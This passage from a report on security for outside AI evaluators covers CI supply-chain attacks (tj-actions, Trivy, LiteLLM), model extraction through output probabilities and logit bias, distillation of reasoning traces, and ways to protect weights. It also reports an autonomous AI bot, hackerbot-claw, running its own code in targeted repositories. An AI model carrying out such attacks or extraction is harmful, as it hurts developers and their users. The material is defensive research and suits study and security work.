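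The website *Pin GitHub Actions* (2025) tracks the 10,000 most popular repositories, while *State of DevSecOps*, by the security software vendor Datadog, covers organisations. Datadog's figures on pinning appear in Help Net Security's *Your dependencies are 278 days out of date* and TechTarget's *5 DevSecOps risks putting your software supply chain at risk* (2026).

| Study | What it counted | Any use of hashes | Hashes for every action |
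|---|---|---|---|
| Koishybayev and colleagues | Public repositories that used outside actions | Under 2% | Not given |
| Abrokwah and Ghaleb | Workflows in active projects | 6.3% | Not given |
| *Pin GitHub Actions* | The most popular repositories, leaving out the 40% or so that used no actions | Not given | 3% |
| Datadog | Organisations using GitHub Actions | 29% | 4%, counting only actions from GitHub's marketplace |

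The rows use different measures, so they don't show whether pinning has become more common. For example, Datadog's 29% includes any organisation with at least one pinned action, even if it has hundreds of workflows. But in all four studies, most people let outsiders change the code in their pipelines without their approval.

*An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found that some programmers have shifted from short tags such as "v5" to complete ones such as "v5.0.1". This is more careful, because maintainers move the short tag with each update and normally leave the complete one alone. But it offers little protection from an attacker who controls the maintainer's account and can therefore move either tag.

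Kubo, Kanei and colleagues studied 338,812 repositories and surveyed about 100 developers to find out why few projects followed GitHub's security advice. Some developers had not heard of the advice or had misunderstood it, and others worried about the ongoing work of following it.

### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025 an attacker exploited this trust on a large scale. The action tj-actions/changed-files tells a pipeline which files a programmer has changed. OSV's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that on March 14 and 15 the action's tags, from version 1 to version 45.0.7, pointed to a single malicious commit. Even workflows that had used the same version tag for years ran the attacker's code.

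The code wrote the pipeline's secrets into its logs. GitHub shows the logs of public projects to outsiders, so they could read the secrets. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, says the secrets included access keys, GitHub tokens, private cryptographic keys and tokens for npm, a site that distributes JavaScript packages.

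About 23,000 repositories used the action, according to press coverage cited in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026). The security company Endor Labs found exposed secrets in only 218 repositories, about 1% of that number. A repository exposed secrets only if its workflow ran during the attack and the job had access to secrets. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* describes secrets exposed across "a large population of affected repositories", which fits the 23,000 repositories that used the action better than the 218 known to have exposed secrets.

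The number is small partly because of luck. The attacker's code ran in every workflow that called it, and the same access could have let it change what a project published. The 1% figure may also understate the risk to evaluators, because their pipelines are more likely than most to hold a key worth stealing.

### How attackers got into Trivy twice

Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy, traces the start of the attack on Trivy to late February 2026 in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of the project's GitHub pipeline and stole a token with wide permissions.

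Aqua has confirmed the theft, but who carried it out is less certain. The security company Integrity360 attributes this first break-in to an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw. Datadog (2026) describes hackerbot-claw as an AI-powered campaign that ran its own code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. Datadog also found that 38% of organisations had a workflow with the kinds of weakness such attacks exploit.

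The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a reprint of the maintainers' advisory, says that the replacement took a few days and that the attacker could have used a still-valid token during that time to steal the new credentials. Aqua's post also says that some credentials remained valid.

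The two explanations call for different remedies. If the team overlooked an old credential, it needed a better list of the credentials it had issued. If the attacker was stealing replacements as the team issued them, even a perfect list would have failed unless the team cut off all access before issuing new credentials. Neither account proves which happened.

The attacker returned on March 19 at about 17:43 UTC and moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy in a GitHub pipeline, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner. The attacker copied author names and dates from the real commits onto the fake ones. The attacker also published a malicious version of Trivy through the project's own release pipeline, so a signed record of the build would have pointed to the right pipeline.

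The malicious code collected credentials and then let the real scan run, so users saw the results they expected (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group whose name appears in the code. Aqua calls that attribution plausible but notes that someone else could have put the name there.

Aqua says it identified and contained the attack about three hours after it started. But the advisory shows that trivy-action remained dangerous until the next morning, and on March 22 the attacker published two more malicious versions of Trivy as container images. The attacker also made some of Aqua's private repositories public that day. Aqua has found no sign that the attack reached its commercial products. It builds those on a separate system, using a copy of Trivy that lags behind the public one.

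### Which Trivy users were safe

The advisory lists how long each malicious component was available and who could have run it. In the last column, a digest is a fingerprint that identifies one exact container image, as a commit hash identifies one exact version of code.

| Component | Time exposed | Who could have run it | Who was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy itself | About 3 hours, March 19 | Anyone who fetched the new version or asked for the latest | Users of older versions, of images named by digest, or of copies built from source |
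| trivy-action | About 12 hours, March 19–20 | Workflows that used any tag except 0.35.0 | Workflows pinned to a safe commit from after April 9, 2025 |
| setup-trivy | About 4 hours, March 19 | Workflows that used any tag | Workflows pinned to a safe commit |
| Container images | About 10 hours, March 22–23 | Anyone who fetched either new version or asked for the latest | Users of older versions or of images named by digest |

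Short exposures are more dangerous for pipelines that run often. A pipeline that started once a week at a random time had about a 7% chance of starting during the 12 hours when trivy-action was dangerous (12 of 168 hours), while one that started every hour was certain to. Scanning every change is normally good practice, but here it made people more likely to run the malicious code.

Pinning trivy-action to a commit from before April 9, 2025 did not protect users, because until then trivy-action itself called setup-trivy by a movable tag. The pinned code therefore fetched the malicious setup-trivy. Koishybayev and colleagues had demonstrated this problem and reported it to GitHub four years earlier. To be safe, a user has to check that a pinned action also pins everything it calls.

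The sources also disagree about why the attacker did not move the tag 0.35.0. The advisory attributes this to immutable releases, a GitHub feature meant to stop anyone from changing a release after publication. The maintainers had turned it on for trivy-action on March 4, before publishing 0.35.0. Aqua's post gives the same explanation in one place, but elsewhere it says that 0.35.0 already pointed to the code from which the attacker built the fakes, so replacing it would have been awkward and might have drawn attention to the newest release.

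Both explanations could be true, and neither source reports that the attacker tried to move the tag and failed, so it would be risky to treat 0.35.0 as proof that the feature works. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" label beside the poisoned tags. Aqua suspects that the attacker moved the tags and then published them as immutable releases, which locked the malicious versions in place. The maintainers later had to delete those tags and could not reuse the names.

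### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Five days after the attack on Trivy, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. A program that uses it may therefore hold keys to several companies' models, and evaluators' harnesses often do. The malicious versions searched for credentials and sent them to the attacker.

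In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, blame three weaknesses in its pipeline: every step shared one environment, the credentials for publishing new versions were stored there permanently, and the pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it. They believe that a malicious copy of Trivy read the credentials during a scan and that the attacker then used them to publish the fake versions. LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub's service, so the problem is not limited to GitHub.

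The link from Trivy to LiteLLM is well supported. Of the two main accounts, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states it as a fact, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believed it but was still investigating. PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the site where most programmers download Python packages, and its staff helped LiteLLM respond to the incident.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which ran the servers, says 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported them. PyPI's download figures fit the longer time better. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or 68,000 in 40 minutes. Over 152 minutes the usual total would be about 258,000. The malicious downloads were 46% of that, which is consistent with PyPI's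 estimate that 40–50% of installations did not pin a version and so took the newest one.

The number of downloads may exceed the number of victims, since one pipeline may download the same package many times a day. Some victims may not know they use LiteLLM, because other packages, such as tools for building AI agents, install it automatically. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its packages.

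### Mercor and Meta's pause

Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, is the best-known victim of the LiteLLM attack. It confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Nobody has confirmed what the intruders took. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims. Researchers at Wiz think Lapsus$ was working with TeamPCP, which would explain how Lapsus$ got the data, but this is also unconfirmed.

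Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which relies on reporting by *Wired*. Meta has not commented publicly. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not stopped its projects with Mercor. The Next Web reports that the stolen data may show how several AI companies choose and label their training data, information a competitor could use to build a similar model.

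If that is right, the attack reached some of the AI industry's most closely guarded secrets without anyone breaking into an AI developer. The attacker moved from a scanner to a library, then to a supplier. The breach at Mercor may also have helped the outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. The Next Web also reports that the European Union's cybersecurity service attributed a breach at the European Commission to the same campaign.

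### What evaluators share

None of these accounts names a third-party evaluator of AI models as a victim. The closest case is FutureSearch, an AI company that installed LiteLLM and was the first to report the malicious code to PyPI. Integrity360 says the code crashed FutureSearch's system, which would have made it easy to notice. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the attack did not affect any of its users.

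That is only weak evidence that evaluators were unaffected. Most of the organisations that downloaded the malicious versions have never been publicly identified, and a company that had a key stolen has little reason to announce it. An evaluator could also have had a key stolen without noticing, because the compromised scanner still produced normal results.

Evaluators that look independent may depend on the same tools. Suppose a developer gives three evaluators access to an unreleased model and assumes a break-in at one would leave the other two safe. If all three scan their code with trivy-action and refer to it by tag, an attacker who moves the tag to malicious code can reach all three on the same day. The developer would then have to revoke every evaluator's keys at once, perhaps a week before the model's release. The developer's own pipelines may also have run the same scanner.

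Evaluators with sensible security procedures could still all use the same scanner, and reviewing each evaluator separately might not reveal this. The developer would have to compare the evaluators' lists of software, including the packages that their tools install automatically. Most evaluators could draw up such a list with little effort, but they would need to keep it confidential because an attacker could use it to choose which tools to poison.

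Evaluators can probably reduce their risk more by limiting what each tool can access than by each choosing a different scanner. A popular tool is a more attractive target, but more people are watching it. Someone reported the malicious LiteLLM packages within 80 minutes, while an obscure library might have stayed compromised for months.

### Limiting what a poisoned tool can steal

The most effective change is to run scanners where there are no valuable keys. After the attack, LiteLLM began moving its tests, scans and publishing into separate environments so that a malicious scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. An evaluator can do the same by scanning its harness in one job and calling the developer's model in another. The scanner could still leak anything confidential in the code, such as secret test questions. For a very sensitive evaluation, the scanner can run on a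 machine with no internet connection, using a list of known flaws downloaded beforehand.

Pinning takes less work and would have protected most users of trivy-action and tj-actions/changed-files. GitHub lets an organisation block any workflow that refers to an action without a full commit hash. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, recommends this setting because a written rule has no effect unless someone enforces it. It also advises projects to drop outside actions that a few lines of their own code could replace. Python programmers can pin packages with a lock file, which records each package's fingerprint as well as its version number.

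However, pinned software does not receive security fixes until someone updates it. Koishybayev and colleagues found that 18% of repositories used at least one action that lacked a security fix, and pinning without regular updates could increase that share. Automated tools can suggest updates, but a person has to check them. Anyone who pinned trivy-action to the malicious commit on March 19 would have kept running it after the maintainers repaired the tags.

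Waiting a few days before installing a new version also helps. PyPI gives three days as an example, far longer than the malicious LiteLLM packages were available. A delay protects less against a moved tag, because the version looks old. It also depends on somebody else finding the problem first. If everyone waited three days, no crash on a user's system would reveal the problem during that time, and discovery would depend on researchers who examine new packages. PyPI works with such researchers, so the delay should still be useful.

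Many projects could also stop storing permanent credentials for publishing. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system gives a pipeline a short-lived token when it needs to publish. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, a scan of 152,000 repositories behind Python packages found that 44,000 still used stored tokens. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishers.

An evaluator that has run a compromised tool should assume that the attacker has every secret the tool could reach, even if the logs look normal. It should immediately tell the developers whose models it tests, because they can cancel its keys without relying on a machine that the attacker may still control. The evaluator should get new keys only after every old one has stopped working and it has rebuilt the affected machines. This may interrupt an evaluation for a few days, so the contract should allow extra time. Otherwise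 an evaluator with a deadline will be tempted to replace its keys one by one while it keeps working, and the attacker may be able to steal the new ones too.

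## Copying a model through its outputs

Someone who can query a model may be able to copy part of it without breaking into anything, because its answers carry information about how it works. Security researchers call this model extraction, and the term covers three different results. An attacker might recover some of the weights (also called parameters). The recovered weights are exact, but a few weights can't do anything without the rest. An attacker might instead learn only a fact about the architecture, such as the model's size. The third possibility is to collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, which engineers call distillation. Distillation can produce a working substitute but recovers none of the original weights.

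Distillation is also a normal way for AI companies to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own products. The disputes concern companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

### Recovering the final layer of OpenAI's models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that outsiders can recover parameters. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers studied five models the company offered in January 2024, all now long out of date. They worked out each model's exact internal width, and OpenAI confirmed the results.

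A language model represents a text as a list of numbers, and its final layer uses that list to compute a score for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary. The length of the list is called the model's width. A model with a width of 4,096 may score 100,000 word-pieces, but those scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, so someone who collects enough detailed output probabilities can work out the width.

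| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the final layer itself only for ada and babbage. They did not try it on the other three, in order to protect OpenAI's weights. (One sentence in the paper says that both attacks worked on all five models, but the table of results marks these three as not attempted.)

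The final layer is a small part of a model. The smallest version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its final layer holds about 131 million of the model's roughly 7 billion weights, or 2%. The recovered weights also differed from the real ones by an unknown mathematical transformation. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers and no immediate practical consequence of learning this one. They did the work mainly to show that such attacks on commercial models were possible.

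Before publishing, the researchers warned every service they knew to be vulnerable and deleted the data they had extracted. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack had relied on two optional features, one that reported output probabilities and another, called logit bias, that let customers make chosen words more or less likely. It cost about a tenth as much with both features, so one proposed defence was to stop customers from combining them.

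Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. For under $1,000, they estimated the width of a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096. Their measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they reasoned that errors would push it upwards and that developers usually choose powers of two. OpenAI had asked Carlini's team not to publish this kind of number, but Finlayson's team published its estimate.

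Carlini and colleagues concentrated on defences, while Finlayson and colleagues argued that developers might do better not to fix the weakness. Detailed outputs act as a signature of the model that produced them, and the signature changes when the developer retrains the model, so customers could use it to detect unannounced updates. An evaluator could use it to check whether the model on sale is the one it tested, but would lose that check if the developer hid the probabilities.

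Later work has examined what else a model's outputs reveal. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) restates the 2024 result and extends the theory to the second-to-last layer. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), even the scores of the 20 most likely word-pieces, which a standard API may supply, can reveal attributes that the user did not ask about. This is more a privacy problem than a way to copy the model, because those attributes are not parameters. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) is more relevant to copying, because it reports that outsiders can partly recover the hidden reasoning of many current models.

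### The public record on distillation

In 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, might have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI was alleging misuse of its API rather than illegal access. The law and policy site Just Security adds that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API.

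Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

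The alleged volumes then grew. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. By September, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba 151 million exchanges between May and July, from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

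The US government has made the same accusation. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. OpenAI made a new accusation against Moonshot at the end of September, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

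The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February claims when the trade publication TechInformed covered them. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the US government's accusations and said China takes intellectual property seriously. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and described the claims as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper.

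Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies it accused and supports limits on chip exports to China. It argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for such limits. Fortune (2026) reported the complaint alongside Anthropic's own agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and information from other firms, but it has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the identification.

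Large-scale distillation probably took place, since several developers and agencies describe similar behaviour and Tian defended the technique more than he denied its use. It is much less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic says its rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but a count of exchanges does not measure what a model learned from them.

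### What an evaluator's access adds

The table compares an evaluator's access with that of an ordinary customer, who can already distil a released model. The entries in its last column are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Ordinary customer | Evaluator | Extra value to someone copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Limited by the account and the budget | Often higher limits | Small |
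| Output probabilities | None, or only for the likeliest word-pieces | Sometimes fuller figures | Moderate |
| Reasoning | Often hidden or summarised | Sometimes the raw text | Large |
| Safeguards | On | Sometimes reduced or off | Large for dangerous subjects, small for others |
| Unreleased models | No access | Access for days or weeks | Depends on whether the developer later releases the model |

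A higher query limit for evaluators adds little risk, because a copier can get the same volume by opening more accounts, but it would make the copying harder to notice. Someone who misused an evaluator's account for a week could match the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek by sending one request every four seconds, which would look like a normal evaluation. Matching the 13 million attributed to MiniMax in a week would take about 21 requests a second, which the developer would be more likely to question.

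Detailed probabilities reveal the model's width and also help with distillation. An ordinary answer shows only which words the model chose, while a full set of probabilities also shows how likely the alternatives were, so an imitator learns more from each query.

For someone copying a model, raw reasoning is probably the most valuable addition to ordinary outputs. Anthropic says that DeepSeek tried to get Claude to produce step-by-step reasoning for use as training data, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The joint advisory also lists reasoning among the targets. Some evaluators receive raw reasoning directly because they need it to check whether a model is deceiving them or has detected that it is being tested. Their stored transcripts may therefore contain the reasoning that copiers work hard to extract.

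Access to a model without safeguards greatly helps someone who wants to train an imitation that can assist with weapons or cyberattacks, because the public version would refuse many of the necessary questions. But that person could also just ask the questions and use the answers, which is quicker than training a model on them. The access makes little difference to someone who wants an imitation that writes good code.

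Early access to an unreleased model usually helps a copier only until the release. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch, so copiers clearly want the latest version. A copier who used an outside evaluator's account to query Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release would have had a head start of about a week. The advantage is much greater for a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which has no public version for copiers to query.

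No one has publicly traced any of the campaigns described here to a third-party evaluator's account. The joint advisory describes access through ordinary APIs, cloud providers, shared subscriptions and resellers. The closest link is Anthropic's remark that fraudulent accounts most often came in through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, where it has since tightened its checks. That suggests people posing as researchers rather than known evaluators misusing their access. Carlini and colleagues, who did extract weights, had OpenAI's permission.

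An established evaluator would also have a lot to lose by copying a client's model, since no developer would work with it again. That would not deter a thief who had stolen the evaluator's API keys or transcripts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief news summary, says that the copiers used stolen API keys and bought other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, treats bought conversations as harder to stop than direct queries. If copiers will pay for customers' transcripts, an evaluator's transcripts with raw reasoning would be worth stealing.

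### What the defences cost an evaluation

Developers can make distillation harder, but most ways of doing so also make testing harder. Hurel and colleagues warn that strict limits on access have already restricted where and how independent researchers can run meaningful tests. Developers also have a stake in the test results, so they may be tempted to overstate the danger of copying. For a released model with ordinary features, special limits on evaluators would do very little to prevent copying.

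**Rate limits.** If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer caps the account at 5,000, the chance falls to 39%, and the evaluator will probably report that it found nothing. Tests of agents need even more requests, because one task may involve a hundred of them. At that rate, 30,000 attempts would take 3 million requests, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. No single cap can allow every legitimate test and prevent all copying. It would be better for the evaluator to estimate its needs in advance and for the developer to set a budget for that evaluation, with a quick way to raise it.

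**Withheld or coarser probabilities.** A developer can hide the probabilities, round them or add random noise. If it rounds to the nearest percent, a one in 10,000 chance appears as zero. With exact figures, an evaluator could sometimes calculate the chance of a particular short answer directly instead of running thousands of conversations. Withholding probabilities may therefore require more queries, which conflicts with a strict rate limit.

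Finlayson and colleagues also thought that hiding probabilities would not fully protect a model's width as long as customers could still use logit bias. Removing logit bias would defend against every method they knew of, but customers use logit bias for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words. Protecting the width is a poor reason to withhold anything from a vetted evaluator, since knowing the width does not let anyone run the model. A better reason to withhold probabilities is that they help with distillation, though this applies mainly to unreleased models.

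Some defences could mislead an evaluator. Carlini and colleagues describe a way to make a model look wider than it is, and Anthropic is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for training an imitator. If such defences apply to the evaluator's account, the evaluator should know, because they might affect its results. If they apply only to customers, the evaluator is testing a slightly different product from the one customers use.

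**Query review.** Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive requests that concentrate on a few valuable abilities. Evaluations can fit the same pattern, since a harness may send thousands of variations on one kind of coding problem. An automatic system could suspend an evaluator's account during a test, so the developer should register the account beforehand and have a person investigate any alarm. Carlini and colleagues also caution that attackers can often evade this kind of detection.

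Reviewing the content of queries would also show the developer the test questions and break any promise of zero data retention. The developer could instead compare the number, size and timing of requests with the evaluator's plan, though this would catch only large-scale copying.

**Contract bans on training.** A contract can forbid the evaluator to train models on the transcripts or share them with anyone who might. A narrowly worded ban interferes little with the evaluation, but a ban on all training would also stop the evaluator from using transcripts to build classifiers that detect deception or grade answers. The contract should allow such tools and say who may keep them. The developer would struggle to detect a breach, and the ban does not bind someone who steals the transcripts. Evaluators should therefore leave raw reasoning on the developer's systems when they can analyse it there,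 and set a deletion date for any copies they hold that gives other people time to check the findings.

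## Giving auditors the weights without losing them

Losing a model's weights is worse than having someone train an imitation on its answers, because the imitation is only a substitute and the developer can slow the copying. Anyone who obtains the weights has the model itself and can run it without filters or monitoring for as long as they like. At least two developers have lost control of weights after giving them to outsiders.

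Meta approved the researchers who received its LLaMA model but could not check what each of them did with the file, and the model leaked in 2023. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that the file was a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral knew which customer was responsible, but the file was already public.

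Meta shared its weights to support research and Mistral shared its weights to serve a customer, so neither leak came from an audit. They show that vetting and business relationships sometimes fail to protect weights, but not how often, because nobody has counted the recipients who kept their copies safe.

Auditors have almost no track record, good or bad, of protecting model weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, and that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Trask and colleagues give no example, and Charnock and colleagues had found none for closed models by January 2026.

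### RAND's attack routes and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the most detailed public guide to protecting weights and lists 38 ways to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and included a method if someone had used it in the real world or if experts thought it credible. The methods range from stealing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Several could apply to an outside audit, including those that exploit vendors with access to information or extra copies kept in less secure places.

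RAND also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that would affect an audit |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant staff can reach the weights, and the system logs their access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and the developer tracks copies |
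| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Enclaves protect weights in use, and hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights sit on an isolated network, and everyone works under supervision |

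At SL3 and above, even the developer's authorised researchers can't read the weights directly. An auditor who took home a copy would therefore have freer access to the weights than the people who built the model. The auditor would also have to match the developer's security, because a thief would target the less secure copy. SL3 calls for continual penetration testing and a security team with experience of sophisticated attackers, which few small non-profits could afford.

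RAND does not say which models need which level. It judged SL5 impossible to reach in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some insisted that securing weights requires cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease this conflict. Such interfaces would help auditors, since someone who can use the weights but not copy them adds less risk than another person with the file.

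In July 2026 RAND extended the framework to know-how, which an auditor can carry away without copying any data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better, and defines five matching security levels. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of these techniques. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or limiting how much of this knowledge any one person or system holds.

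### Four ways to look inside a model

The evaluator also has something to protect. If the developer sees the test questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, and the test will then measure memory as well as ability. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the conflict with sets. Let P_D be what the developer wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs to know. A privacy problem exists if the two sets overlap:

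P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The privacy problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information, P_E, also overlaps with what the developer needs to know, R_D. For example, an evaluator may need to run code on weights the developer will not show, while the developer wants to read that code, which would reveal the test. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements protect developers better than evaluators.

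Developers could permit deep inspection in at least four ways, which divide the risk differently.

| | Supervised secure room | Remote interface | Enclave with attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor sends | Staff, with approved tools | Requests, or code for review | Encrypted questions and code | An agreed test |
| Where the model runs | The developer's isolated machines | The developer's servers | A sealed part of a machine, often in a cloud | The developer's machines |
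| What comes back | Notes and results that the developer has checked | Permitted measurements | Results that both sides agreed to release | Answers, with proof of how the model produced them |
| What the developer must trust | The visiting staff and its own guards | The interface and the people who review code | The chip maker, the machine's operator and the software inside | The mathematics and the software that implements it |
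| What the auditor must trust | That the developer is showing the real model | That the developer ran the test honestly | The same parties as the developer | The same, and that customers get the model tested |
| What remains difficult or impossible | Hiding the questions; using the auditor's own large systems | Hiding the questions; tests the interface does not support | Unplanned exploration; models spread over many machines | Most tests of large models |

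### Secure rooms and remote interfaces

In a secure room, the auditor works at the developer's terminal without a phone or internet connection, and the developer checks everything that leaves. RAND's SL5 describes similar conditions for stored weights, with data transfer rules that stop even approved staff from removing large amounts of data. An auditor in the room can change plans after seeing a surprising result, which is much harder when someone has to approve each program in advance. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site evaluation preferred but currently unfeasible.

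A secure room protects weights much better than it protects ideas. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers, but RAND notes that an engineer can remember a model's architecture. The developer can limit this risk by hiding details that the test doesn't require, such as the names and sizes of the model's layers. The auditor also has reason to worry about the developer, who owns the machines and could record the test or load a better-behaved version of the model.

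A remote interface lets auditors work without travelling. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers a fixed set of operations on them. RAND describes a version for fine-tuning with only two operations. The researcher can send the numbers that represent a text and get back the output of the model's final layer, or send gradients for the final layer and get back the gradients of the inputs. RAND would allow only trusted researchers to use these operations.

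The designer has to consider what a user could learn from many requests combined. An operation that returned a single weight would reveal the whole model if repeated often enough. RAND also warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights if allowed to run the model with any loss function and see the result. Yet Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning with a custom loss function in their deepest level of access. To offer this access safely, a developer would need to review each loss function or show the auditor only coarse results.

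The auditor can also send whole programs. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried this on training data instead of weights. As OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* explains, the evaluator wrote a search program using mock data with the same structure as the real data. EleutherAI could read the program before running it on more than 200,000 private documents, and it checked the results before releasing a summary.

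The program searched for documents about three common biological agents. It found 79% of the relevant documents for one and about 60% for each of the others, but most of its results for those two were irrelevant. The project team could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, the evaluator would not know what the search had missed and could not browse the data to find out. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure beforehand how well their methods work. It deferred the problem of proving that the developer ran the right program on the right data.

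### How an enclave keeps both sides' secrets

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to look into. The chip encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The manufacturer also builds a secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements, called attestations, about the software it is running.

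*Double Blind Evals* describes how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave to test a model without showing each other their secrets:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, and the chip signs the full list of hashes.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. They include a fresh random number in the request, so nobody can reuse an old attestation.
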